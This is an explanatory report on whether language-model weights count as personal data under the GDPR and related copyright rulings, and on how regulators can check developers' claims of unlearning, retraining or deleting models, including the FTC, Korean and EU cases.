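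Poireault (2026) reports in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* that the ICO expects developers to identify a lawful basis for training on personal data, explain what they do with it, let people exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. Jameson notes in *Mind the gap* that the status of models is one of five topics in these expectations. The regulator is also concerned about the growing number of reports that people can extract training data, which may include email signatures and passwords.

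An earlier statement gives a clearer idea of how the ICO sees the weights. In December 2024 the ICO rejected the idea that a developer can delete someone's data by filtering the model's output, as A&O Shearman's *ICO publish outcome report on AI consultation series* recounts. Filtering falls short of deletion only if the model may still hold the data. The CNIL's position is compatible with this, because a good filter can keep personal data from a chatbot's users without removing anything from the weights on the developer's servers.

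Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that the ICO has conceded that current training practices "present technical challenges" under UK law and has taken the problem to the government. The commitments the ICO has published are modest. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who do not use its products, and Apple promised to describe its exclusion filters, but neither measure would tell a person whether a model holds their address.

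The Irish regulator is especially important because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025. It covers transparency, legal basis, the right to object and the amount of data companies use, but has no chapter on whether weights are personal data. The Irish approach helps with that question mainly because the regulator talks to companies before launch, when it can still ask them to keep records and run tests that would be hard to reconstruct later.

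### The same weights in different hands

In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the agency could match the codes to people. The comments were personal data for the agency, but could be anonymous for Deloitte if it had no reasonable means of identifying the writers.

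The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July for public consultation, apply this ruling to anonymous data in general. The 2024 opinion already considered who could access a model, but it treated anonymity as a property of the model itself. Under the draft guidelines, an authority has to assess for whom the weights are anonymous.

The draft also limits how far a company can use the ruling to avoid its duties. If an organisation is reasonably likely to pass data on, and nobody can rule out that the recipient could identify people, the data count as personal for the transfer and for the recipient, and indirectly for the organisation that passes them on. Anyone who processes data on a company's behalf must judge whether the data are personal from the company's perspective, so the company cannot make data anonymous by hiring a contractor who does not know the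 names.

**The developer** has the weights and usually the training data, so it can run any attack and compare the results with the original text. It therefore has the least excuse for not knowing whether the weights hold personal data. Suppose it tests the model thoroughly, finds nothing about the Cork residents and publishes the weights for anyone to download. It has still released personal data if a specialist who downloads them might be able to extract an address.

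**A company that rents access** sends prompts to the developer's servers and gets text back. The draft does not require an assessment for an organisation that cannot access the data, is unlikely to receive them and has no meaningful connection to anyone who can access them. The company has a contract with the developer, so it may not meet all three conditions, but it has a good argument that the weights are not personal data in its hands. If the chatbot gives it a resident's address, that address is personal data whether or not the weights are.

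The customer may also share legal responsibility for the processing with the developer. According to Slaughter and May's *ICO Gen AI consultation response*, the ICO earlier took the view that customers of closed models can lack meaningful control over how the model handles data, and it saw joint responsibility as a possible solution.

**Someone who downloads the weights** is in a much weaker position than the renting customer. A hospital that runs an open model on its own servers to summarise letters, for example, can query the model without limit, read the token probabilities and remove any filter. So can a rogue employee or a hacker who steals a copy. The licence may forbid extraction, but the EDPB does not treat a contract term as a legal prohibition. The hospital also cannot rely on its own lack of expertise if it could easily hire someone to do the extraction, and the EDPB cautions against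 arguing that nobody would be motivated to try.

Yet the hospital probably has no list of the people in the training data, so it does not know whose details to look for. In practice it has to rely on the developer's documentation and tests. The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, in which several regulators work together, says in *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models* that developers who release an open model trained on personal data should consider that they will not control what others do with it.

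Whether weights count as personal data can also change over time. Better attacks or a leak of related data can turn anonymous weights into personal data, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make identification faster and cheaper. A developer's test report from 2024 may therefore be weak evidence about a model still in use in 2026.

### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that information is not personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person it relates to, even if a later recipient could. The amendment is part of a package known as the digital omnibus.

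The second rule conflicts with the Board's draft guidelines. Under the guidelines, a developer that cannot identify anyone from its weights may still be releasing personal data if someone who downloads them can identify people. That developer could argue under the Commission's text that it never held personal data in the weights, although the downloader might hold some.

The proposal also covers sensitive data, such as health information, that ends up in AI training despite precautions. A developer that finds such data in its training set or model would have to remove the data or, if that took disproportionate effort, stop the model from disclosing it. The Commission evidently does not share Hamburg's view, because a rule about sensitive data in a model would be unnecessary if models never held personal data.

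The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers in February 2026 to reject the proposed new definition of personal data. The Council, which represents the national governments, settled its position on the data omnibus in October 2026. The existing definition, as the Court interpreted it in *EDPS v SRB*, applies until the Council and the European Parliament adopt the same text and that text takes effect.

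### Copies of works in the weights

Courts have faced a similar question in copyright cases. Two judgments issued a week apart in November 2025, one in London and one in Munich, seemed to contradict each other.

GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Simple prompts had got ChatGPT to reproduce much of the lyrics. OpenAI argued that its models did not store particular texts, but only reflected what they had learned from the training data as a whole. The Munich court ruled that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It found that the models had memorised them and that the weights therefore contained copies under German law. Although the copies took the form of probabilities, they counted because the lyrics could be made perceptible again with technical means. The court also held that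 the exception for text and data mining did not cover such copies. OpenAI appealed.

In London, Getty Images had already dropped its claim about training. One of its remaining claims was that Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy" into the UK by making its image generator, Stable Diffusion, available there. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, not because the weights stored its photographs. The High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy, but held that it had to contain a copy or have contained one at some point. The court found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained one.

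The judgments conflict less than the headlines suggested. The Munich court saw lyrics in the model's output and inferred that they were in the weights. In the London case, the claimant did not dispute that the weights contained none of its pictures. The judge therefore did not have to decide what follows when a model has memorised a work, and a British songwriter with the same evidence as GEMA might still win.

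As of March 2026 the London ruling was under appeal, according to Mondaq's *House of Lords Committee endorses licensing-first approach to AI and copyright*. If the ruling stands, a developer can train a model abroad and offer it in the UK without importing infringing copies, provided the weights do not store any. Rättzén described this loophole. The Munich court's reasoning would close it only for memorised works, so a rightsholder would have to extract each work from the model to benefit.

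Neither ruling decides how the GDPR applies. Copyright protects an author's expression, whereas personal data can be any information about a person, however it is worded. If a model generates a new sentence saying that Ms Twomey objected to the flats, it has not copied the newspaper's article, but it may have revealed her personal data. The Munich judgment is still useful to a privacy regulator because it rejects the argument that weights cannot contain something if they express it as probabilities.

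### How far a test can decide the question

Suppose a tester gives a model the opening of the Cork report, and the model continues with two paragraphs that include Ms Twomey's name and address. If the passage is too long to be a lucky guess and the prompt did not contain those details, the weights hold her personal data for anyone who can do what the tester did. No further statistics are needed, because under the draft guidelines success against one person is enough. The guidelines also count data that mix personal and anonymous information as personal unless the holder treats the parts separately. The holder cannot separate Ms Twomey's data from the rest of the weights, so the weights as a whole count as personal data.

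The result applies only to that model. Another developer may have trained a model on the same report without the model memorising it. Similarly, researchers could extract far more of *The Alchemist* from one model than from another of similar size.

Some extractions are possible but hard to call reasonably likely. In the experiment by Hayes and colleagues, the easiest to extract of the texts that their test had correctly identified would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. That effort is not necessarily disproportionate, because at 50 tokens per attempt and $10 per million tokens, the output would cost $115. A better reason to doubt that extraction is reasonably likely is that only about two of the 230,000 outputs would be right, and an attacker who did not already know the text could not tell which.

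In a similar example from the EDPB, an organisation uses a dataset to estimate the salaries of a company's employees. It has good confidence that one estimate is right, but can only guess which. The Board does not count this as identification. Membership inference on a single document usually fails to identify a person for the same reason. If only 30% of positive reports are right, as in the example of the 10,000 Irish articles, an employer or journalist learns little about Ms Twomey from a report that a model trained on a page about her.

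It can also be unclear whether a correct answer came from a person's data. The EDPB proposes comparing a model trained on the original data with one trained on the same data without that person's records. If only the first model reveals something about Ms Twomey, the information came from her records. If both give the same answer, it came from general patterns, such as what is typical of people in her town, and does not make the weights personal data.

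This is the same kind of comparison that defines influence, and it is just as expensive because it requires a second training run. But it avoids the problem of the Irish and British ferry reports, where leaving out either country's newspapers changed nothing. *D′* leaves out every record about Ms Twomey, from whatever country, so no copies remain to mask the effect. For the same reason, the comparison cannot show whether the Irish or the British copy was responsible. When a comparison is impossible, the draft lets a company argue instead that the answer could have come from general knowledge.

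Failed attacks are harder to interpret. Suppose a developer picks 3,000 people at random from its training data, uses the same attack to try to extract each person's data from the model, and fails every time. If *p* is the share of people in the training data whose data this attack could extract, the chance of 3,000 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the attack works on at most one person in a thousand.

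If the training data include 10 million people, the result is compatible with as many as 10,000 whose data the attack could extract. The 2024 opinion requires the risk to be insignificant for every person in the data, which random testing cannot realistically establish. If the model had memorised only one person's details, the developer would have to test 95% of the 10 million to have a 95% chance of finding that person.

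A developer is more likely to find personal data in a model if it first tests the most likely cases, such as people whose details appear many times in the training data. Even then, as the EDPB notes, the results are evidence only about the attacks the developer tried, and someone may later devise a better one.

Differential privacy gives a guarantee against all attacks, including unknown ones. The training software limits how much each record can change the weights and adds random noise, so that training would be almost as likely to produce the same model without that record. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights trained this way from the start. Google reported that it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

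VaultGemma's guarantee covers each stretch of 1,024 tokens rather than each person. It would protect Ms Twomey well if she appeared only in the Cork newspaper's report. If forty other sites had also carried the story with her name in it, the exponent that limits what the model could reveal about her would be up to forty-one times larger, and the guarantee would give her almost no protection.

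## Checking a claim that data have been removed

Suppose a regulator decides that a developer broke the law by training on the Cork newspaper's archive, and the developer later announces that it has removed the newspaper's data from its model. The developer might have trained a new model without the archive, adjusted the old model's weights, put a filter in front of the old model, or deleted the old model. Someone who can only send prompts may not be able to tell which, because several of these actions produce a chatbot that no longer answers questions about the planning dispute.

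### What "removed" can mean

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that lawmakers and researchers use "unlearning" for several different aims. One is to delete the Cork report from the developer's files, which does not change a model that has already trained on it. A second is to remove the report's effect from the weights, which is much harder because nobody can find the part of the weights that came from one document. A third is to stop the chatbot from repeating the report, which a developer can do without changing the weights.

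Removing the data doesn't guarantee that the output will change, either. If a developer deletes every document that contains a certain phone number and retrains, the new model might still produce the number because it has learned from other documents what phone numbers look like. Bogen and colleagues also tested CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training data included no copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw him because it had trained on personal photographs in which he appeared.

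An order to remove "Irish data" therefore needs to specify what should be removed. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) distinguishes removing particular documents, the usual aim in privacy cases, from removing everything a model could have learned from them. The second aim may be impossible to define as a list of files, because the same information can appear elsewhere in the training data.

Unlearning is the removal of data from a trained model, which should then behave as if the developer had never used the data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of unlearning. Here *D* is again the whole training set, *S* is the newspaper's articles, and *A* is the training procedure.

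- **Exact unlearning** runs the procedure again on the remaining data, so the result is *A*(*D* without *S*).
- **Approximate unlearning** starts from the finished model, *A*(*D*), and adjusts its weights to bring it close to *A*(*D* without *S*), at a fraction of the cost.

Many papers on language models use "unlearning" for neither of these. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term for methods that aim to match a model retrained without a precisely specified set of data. They would call a model that merely refuses to discuss a subject "suppressed" or "aligned". If a developer tells a regulator that its model has "unlearned" an archive, the regulator should ask whether the developer tried to match a model retrained without the archive or only made the model refuse to discuss its contents.

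| What the developer does | Effect on the old weights | What an outsider can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrains from scratch | Discards them | Records or proofs of the new training run | Copies from other sources, and help from the old model |
| Retrains the affected shards | Replaces some of them | The same, plus hashes of the parts that should not change | Whether other shards held the data too |
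| Approximate unlearning | Adjusts them | Whether further training or compression brings the knowledge back | Whether a better attempt would succeed |
| Output filter | None | Answers with and without the filter | What the weights hold |
| Deletes the model | Erases them | Sworn statements, interviews, searches of servers | Hidden copies and models derived from it |

### Retraining without the data

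Retraining from scratch without the data gives the strongest guarantee, because data that never entered the run cannot have changed the weights. An outsider can check the retraining only through records of the new run or the proofs of training described earlier. Both depend on a complete list of the documents to leave out, including copies on other sites.

An outsider who can get token probabilities from both the old and the new model can also compare them. If the developer left out the archive, its articles should be less probable under the new model than under the old one, relative to similar articles that stayed in the data. But merely training the model to avoid the archive's wording could produce the same drop, so the comparison is better at showing that a developer did nothing than at confirming that it retrained. A regulator should ask the developer to keep the old model until the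 check is finished.

Sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated (SISA) training reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning. Before training, the developer divides the data into shards. It then trains a separate model on each shard and combines the models' predictions. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 shards of equal size, that takes about a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining.

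The saving shrinks quickly when there is more to remove. If the developer assigned documents to 20 shards at random, 50 articles would be spread over an average of

20 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) ≈ 18.5

shards, and the developer would have to retrain nearly everything. An archive of thousands of articles would almost certainly reach all of them. The developer could put all Irish data in a shard of its own, but it would first have to sort the training set by country. Bogen and colleagues add that SISA-like methods can't be applied to a model trained in the ordinary way, and that they are very expensive at the scale of generative AI. Each component also sees only a small part of the data, which probably makes for a worse language model.

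Sharding helps an auditor if the developer published a hash of each component's weights when it finished training. The auditor can then confirm that the untouched components have not changed and concentrate on the retrained ones. The hashes don't show which shards contained Irish text, so the auditor still needs the data or a reliable record of its origin.

### Filters and adjusted weights

An output filter is the easiest method to install, and usually the easiest to detect if the regulator has enough access to switch it off and ask the same questions again. If the unfiltered model gives Ms Twomey's address, the developer has hidden the address rather than removed it. Someone with access only to the public chatbot has to keep rephrasing the question, and failing to get the address proves little.

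A filter can require the developer to keep the information it is meant to suppress. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man must be able to recognise Spider-Man. Similarly, a system that filters out Ms Twomey's address must contain the address or some other way to recognise it.

Approximate unlearning does change the weights. A common method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on a text instead of lowering it. If a developer did only that, the model would soon become bad at everything, so most versions also train on text the model should keep. The software then minimises

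λ × (loss on text to keep) − (loss on text to remove),

where λ sets how much the developer cares about preserving the rest of the model. Other methods penalise the model less severely for remembering the text, or train it on random answers.

None of this guarantees a match with a retrained model. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves this for gradient ascent on a simple linear model. Suppose a developer trains one model on dataset A and then B, and another on B and then A. The two models differ slightly at first, and gradient ascent makes their behaviour diverge exponentially. After enough steps, at least one of them must be far from the model that retraining would have produced. The result of unlearning therefore depends on the order of training as well as the data, and a method that worked on one model may fail on another trained on the same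 documents.

### How much comes back after further training

Developers usually test an unlearned model by asking it about the removed material. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that good scores on such tests can create a false sense of security, because straightforward questions do not show whether a differently worded prompt would recover the information. A tester who has the weights can also train the model a little more. If the knowledge returns much faster than a model could learn it from scratch, the developer had only suppressed it.

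In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used six methods to try to remove scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights. The model's accuracy on this material was 78.9% before unlearning. One version of gradient ascent lowered it to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the settings. A single pass of further training brought it back to about 77%.

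The unlearning was also poorly targeted. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell by 12.7 points on the removed text and by 12.8 on the text the model was supposed to keep. The AUC of a membership test on the removed text dropped from 0.71 to 0.42. A model that had never seen the text should score about 0.5, so the weights had not returned to a neutral state. An auditor who finds an AUC well below 0.5 on a well-matched comparison has some evidence that the developer trained the model against those particular documents.

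Some of the regained accuracy may have been new learning, because the further training used all of the removed text. Deeb and Roger (2024) had already addressed this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by training unlearned models on some of the removed facts and testing them on others that could not be guessed from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that even training on unrelated data could almost completely restore what two methods had removed.

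Later work has added a better control, a model retrained without the data. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared several versions of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, as they were trained again on removed facts about invented authors. Models that had unlearned the facts through three common methods recovered them rapidly. The paper's own method slowed this down, but the retrained model learned the facts most slowly. For the Cork archive, a tester could train the supposedly cleaned model on half of the planning reports and ask about the other half, then do the same with a model known not to have used any of them. The difference between the two models' results would measure how much the developer had failed to remove.

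Not all forgetting is reversible. Xu and colleagues also sent models a series of up to 100 removal requests, as a developer might receive from the public. Some models collapsed, losing the text they should have kept as well, and further training restored only some of these. The team found one case of targeted forgetting that seemed permanent and didn't damage the rest of the model, an outcome they describe as exceptionally hard to achieve.

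### How much comes back after compression

Before using a model, companies often compress it by storing each weight with fewer bits. This makes the model cheaper to run but can accidentally undo unlearning.

A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels. Suppose the levels are 0.1 apart and unlearning moved a weight from 0.22 to 0.23. Both values round to 0.2, so the change disappears. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, so levels over the same range would be about 0.006 apart, close enough to preserve the change. Unlearning methods designed to avoid damaging the rest of the model make small changes, the kind that 4-bit rounding erases.

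*QUAIL* (2026) found that after 4-bit compression, more than 99.9% of an unlearned model's weights were identical to those of the original. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that in Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, 4-bit compression harmed unlearning most, while 8-bit compression usually gave results close to those of the uncompressed model. Unlearning by plain gradient ascent survived even 4-bit compression, but only because it had changed the model so much that the model was far less useful.

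Several methods published in 2026 are better at keeping removed knowledge from returning after compression. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its method on MUSE, a benchmark in which models have to forget news articles or books. After 4-bit compression, a score for knowledge of the removed news rose by 9.4 points to 28.8, while the score for the books fell by 5.4 points to 25.5. With the method in *KUDA* (2026), compression made some scores fluctuate but did not consistently restore the removed knowledge. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports a substantial gain in robustness from perturbing about 0.1% of the weights. An auditor therefore has to test what the compressed model knows, because the number of changed weights doesn't show how much it has forgotten.

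Tests that try to recover removed data need little computing power for anyone with the weights, and a regulator should run them on the version that customers will use. If a test recovers the data, and the same test on a model that never used the data does not, that is strong evidence against the developer's claim. If the tests recover nothing, other attempts might still succeed. The published experiments used fairly small models, mostly with 6 or 7 billion weights, and usually removed a few thousand texts at most. Removing a whole country's data could be much harder.

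### Why the weights cannot prove removal

Thudi and colleagues argue that an auditor cannot tell from a model's weights alone whether data have been removed, because different training sets can lead to the same weights.

Their argument starts from how training averages over documents. At each step, the software computes an adjustment for each document and applies the average. Suppose a model has one weight, and three documents produce changes of 2, 4 and 6, which average 4. Three other documents that produce changes of 3, 4 and 5 would move the weight by the same amount. If the Cork report produced the change of 6, a model trained on it and a model trained on the other three documents instead can be identical after this step.

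In approximate unlearning, a model is usually said to have forgotten a document if its weights match those that training without the document could produce. But if training on other documents could have produced the original model's weights, that model already meets the definition, and the developer can claim to have removed the document without changing the model.

Exact unlearning has a related weakness when the proof is a training log of the kind used in proof-of-learning. With *w* for the weights, *B* for the logged documents, *g* for one training step and ε for the verifier's tolerance, a re-run step passes if

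distance(*w*ₜ₊₁, *g*(*w*ₜ, *B*)) ≤ ε.

A dishonest developer has the complete log of the original run, so it could forge a new one by replacing only the documents in the steps that used the Cork report and leaving every checkpoint unchanged. Thudi and colleagues produced forged logs of this kind in experiments. They conclude that a developer can only show that it ran a suitable procedure, one that lets outsiders check each stage, because it can't prove unlearning from the resulting model.

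Later researchers have disputed how serious the threat is in practice. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found that the errors in forged training steps were often several orders of magnitude larger than the variation between honest repetitions of a step. A verifier who sets ε according to the variation that hardware causes would therefore catch the existing forgeries. In an earlier paper, Baluta and colleagues argued for accepting no error at all, since a computer with the same hardware and software should reproduce a step exactly. Suliman and colleagues consider that too strict as a general rule, because the original equipment is often unavailable.

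We don't yet know whether someone could build a much better forgery. Suliman and colleagues show that for simple networks there may be infinitely many batches of numbers that give exactly the same update. Few of these batches would be valid training data, such as images whose pixels all have permitted values, and they conjecture that finding a valid one may be computationally infeasible.

*The Measure of Deception* (2025) estimates how rare suitable replacements are by bounding the size of the set of them by ε^((*d*−*r*)/2), where *d* is how many numbers describe a training example and *r* is roughly how many independent ways there are to change the example with little effect on the update. If ε is 0.01 and *d* − *r* is 100, the bound is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. This practically rules out an accidental match, but not a deliberate one. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs of unlearning with defences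 against the two known approaches to deliberate forgery.

None of these defences addresses the simpler case in which two countries' data contain identical text. Suppose an Irish and a British newspaper published the same news agency report, word for word. A training step gives the same result whichever copy the developer used, so the error is zero even under the strictest rule. The developer could relabel the Irish copy as British, and re-running the training would not reveal it. The auditor would have to check the crawler's records or the file's history to learn where the text came from.

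### Abilities that outlive the documents

Even if a developer honestly retrains a model, distillation can carry over much of what the old model learned. Suppose the developer deletes the Cork archive, uses the old model to generate 100,000 questions and answers about Irish planning law and local politics, and trains a new model from scratch on these and other permitted data. As with the synthetic text from Toronto, a proof that the training set contains none of the newspaper's articles would be correct, but the new model may still be able to name the people who objected to the flats.

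A developer may do this without intending to evade an order. It may also use the old model only to pick out good web pages or grade the new model's answers. That passes on much less, but the old model has still affected the new one. A regulator who wants to exclude this has to say so in the order and ask which models helped prepare the new training data.

Tests of descent can sometimes show that one model came from another. If a tester has both sets of weights and the models have the same structure, comparing the weights directly is a good start. Training from scratch begins with random weights, so two models trained separately are unlikely to match weight by weight. A model whose training starts from another's weights usually stays fairly close to them.

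Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues developed a test of whether a suspect model was derived from an older one, for cases where the suspect model's weights are secret. Language models tend to remember text from late in training better than text from early on, so the tester checks whether the suspect model gives higher probabilities to documents that came later in the older model's training. If the older model's developer shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model would match that order only by chance, so the test gives a proper p-value. They tried it on more than 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, and the p-value was around one in a hundred million or lower in all but six cases.

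A positive result shows a connection between the new model and the old training run, but not that the Irish data made any difference to the new model. An honest developer's model could also test positive if the developer retrained from scratch but kept the remaining documents in their original order, since the new model would tend to memorize the same late documents. The developer can avoid this by reshuffling the documents before retraining.

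A negative result doesn't exclude distillation. A model that starts from fresh random weights and learns only from the old model's answers probably retains much less of the original training order than a fine-tuned copy does. Further training can also weaken the signal. A canary would help even less, because the old model is unlikely to write out a random string in an answer about planning law. If a press association's canary no longer ranks near the top, that is consistent with removal of its reports, but the new model may still have learned their facts from the old model's answers.

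### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can avoid most of these technical questions by ordering a company to destroy the model. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes this as a new remedy that public authorities and private litigants have begun to seek. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used it since 2019. In its case against Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, the FTC ordered the deletion of "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part, from" that data, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

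The best-documented example is Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept photos it had promised to delete. Everalbum settled in 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information collected from the app's users.

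As proof, the order required a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. It also gave the FTC several ways to follow up:

- The company had to file a sworn compliance report after one year and keep the records needed to demonstrate compliance.
- It had to produce documents within ten days of a written request.
- It had to let the FTC interview anyone connected with the company who agreed to it.
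- FTC staff could pose as customers without identifying themselves.

The order did not require an independent audit or a technical test of the company's remaining models.

The FTC agreed to publish the compliance report after the advocacy group World Privacy Forum objected that people would have to file freedom-of-information requests to see it (World Privacy Forum, *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*). The company, by then renamed Paravision, signed the report in May 2022. The report's only sentence on deletion says that Paravision had submitted its written statements on time. Paravision attached more than 30 signed forms in which individuals confirm that they received a copy of the order.

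Elsewhere in the report, Paravision says it did not train the technology it sells on data from the app. It says its data came from public datasets, consenting employees, and suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area who must obtain consent. The public version contains no list of deleted files and no test results, so readers cannot use it to verify the company's claim. The FTC could have asked for more in private. A false statement would also have exposed the company's chief executive to prosecution, which is a real deterrent but depends on someone discovering that the statement was false.

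Later cases used similar remedies. In 2022, the FTC required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms built with data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' consent, as Akin Gump's *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms* (2022) describes. CyberScoop reports that a proposed settlement required Amazon's camera company Ring to delete algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed.

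The FTC told the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete the photos from its face-recognition system and any algorithms developed with them, and to direct third parties to do the same. HIPAA Journal reports that Rite Aid had 45 days to delete its own photos and videos and 60 days to identify and instruct the third parties. Rite Aid could more easily prove that it sent the instructions than that they were followed, because it could produce a letter without knowing what the recipient did.

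The dating site OkCupid gave photos and demographic data to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 and settled with the FTC over it in 2026. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai then certified to the FTC that it had deleted 3 million photos. It separately told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted any models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and the company did not answer questions about how many models there had been or how long it had used them. Nobody outside Clarifai can tell from these statements whether other models were derived from the deleted ones.

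### The South Korean order

South Korea's order of January 2025 is the clearest example of a regulator ordering a model destroyed because it was built with data from the regulator's own country. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) found that Kakao Pay, a mobile payment company, had sent its users' data to Alipay's Singapore company without proper consent (PIPC, 2025). Alipay used the data to build a model for Apple that scored how likely each customer was to have enough money for App Store purchases.

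Kakao Pay sent data on all its users three times in 2018 to help build the model. From June 2019 to May 2024 it sent data every day, covering about 40 million people in total, including Android users who had no reason to appear in Apple's system. The PIPC fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won, about $4.2 million, and ordered Alipay to destroy the model. In its announcement, the PIPC did not specify what evidence of destruction Alipay must provide.

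In June 2026, a Seoul court upheld the sanctions against Kakao Pay (Sung, 2026, *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*). The ruling did not concern the order to Alipay. *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat* (Asia Business Daily) reports that Kakao Pay was considering an appeal.

The PIPC could make its case without membership inference or influence scores because one Korean company had sent identifiable data about its own customers to a known recipient, for a known model. A regulator would have none of these advantages with a general-purpose chatbot trained on a web crawl, and destroying the chatbot would also destroy what it had learned from every other country's data. An EU authority can order a model's erasure, but it would have to justify the order as proportionate.

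Deleting the old model and its training records also destroys the evidence a regulator would need to test whether a later model descends from it or to check what the original contained. The Everalbum order let the company keep material that the law required it to preserve, including evidence in pending litigation. A regulator that expects a dispute over a successor model could have an independent custodian keep a sealed copy of the old weights and a record of the order in which the training data were used, and set a date for destroying both.

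## Which legal duties can work without this proof

Kakao Pay broke the law by sending its customers' data abroad without proper consent, so South Korea's regulator did not have to test Alipay's model. Lawmakers can make other duties easier to enforce in the same way, by choosing triggers that don't depend on what is inside a model.

### What triggers a duty

| Trigger | Example | What a regulator has to prove | Usual evidence |
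|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting or copying data | GDPR rules on scraping, copyright in the country of copying | That the developer collected or copied the data, and sometimes where | Website logs, contracts, bills for servers |
| The developer's location | GDPR, Article 3(1) | That it has an office or stable staff there, connected with the processing | Company registers, employment contracts |
| Offering the model | AI Act, Article 53 | That customers there can get the model | A test purchase |
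| Content of the training set | A contract that forbids EU data | That particular data were in it | Training records or tests of the model |
| Content of the weights | GDPR duties for someone who stores the model | That someone can recover a person's data from it | Extraction, or comparison with a retrained model |

Investigators don't need to test a model to establish where its developer collects data, has offices and sells the model. For example, most web servers log the time and network address of every visit. If the Cork newspaper's log shows that a developer's crawler downloaded the planning report, the developer collected it, even if a filter later removed it from the training set. But if the developer got the page from Common Crawl, the log shows only Common Crawl's visit.

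Enforcing a duty that depends on what was in the training set requires good records, like those in *Bartz*, or an error-prone test of the model. If the duty depends on what the weights contain, somebody has to examine the model. A law can avoid this only by shifting the burden of proof, as the EDPB did when it told developers to demonstrate that their models are anonymous.

### The AI Act's copyright duty

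Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. For text and data mining, that law lets developers copy works they can lawfully access unless the rightsholder has opted out, for example in a machine-readable file on its website. The policy must include identifying and respecting these opt-outs. According to Recital 106, in the Act's preamble, the duty applies wherever the copying for training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU by following lower standards elsewhere.

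The AI Office therefore has to prove that a company offers its model in the EU and has no adequate policy. It doesn't have to find protected works in the training data or sort anything by country. A false accusation is unlikely, because the company can produce its policy. A small developer can write one cheaply and without revealing many trade secrets.

It is harder to prove that a company ignored its own policy. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), developers who signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promised to use crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages crawlers should avoid. The AI Office also supervises developers who did not sign. A newspaper can use its logs to detect a crawler that disobeyed the file, but not a developer that downloaded someone else's copy of the pages. The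 Commission is studying a registry that would use digital fingerprints to recognise opted-out works wherever they appear. An auditor would still need the training data to check that a developer had used the registry properly.

This duty can create the conflict between copyright laws that Rättzén warns about. Singapore, for example, allows copying for computational analysis and gives rightsholders no opt-out. A company that trains there must still respect opt-outs if it wants to sell the model in the EU, so EU rules govern copying that Singapore allows. Other countries may also apply their own rules to training abroad. Rättzén points out that California, Brazil, China and others have privacy laws that, like the GDPR, apply abroad.

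The usual reply is that the EU is only setting a condition for access to its own market, as it does with safety standards for imported cars. The laws also conflict less than they seem to, because Singapore permits the copying but doesn't require it. A company can obey both by leaving out the opted-out works, but a rival that stays out of the EU can train on more data.

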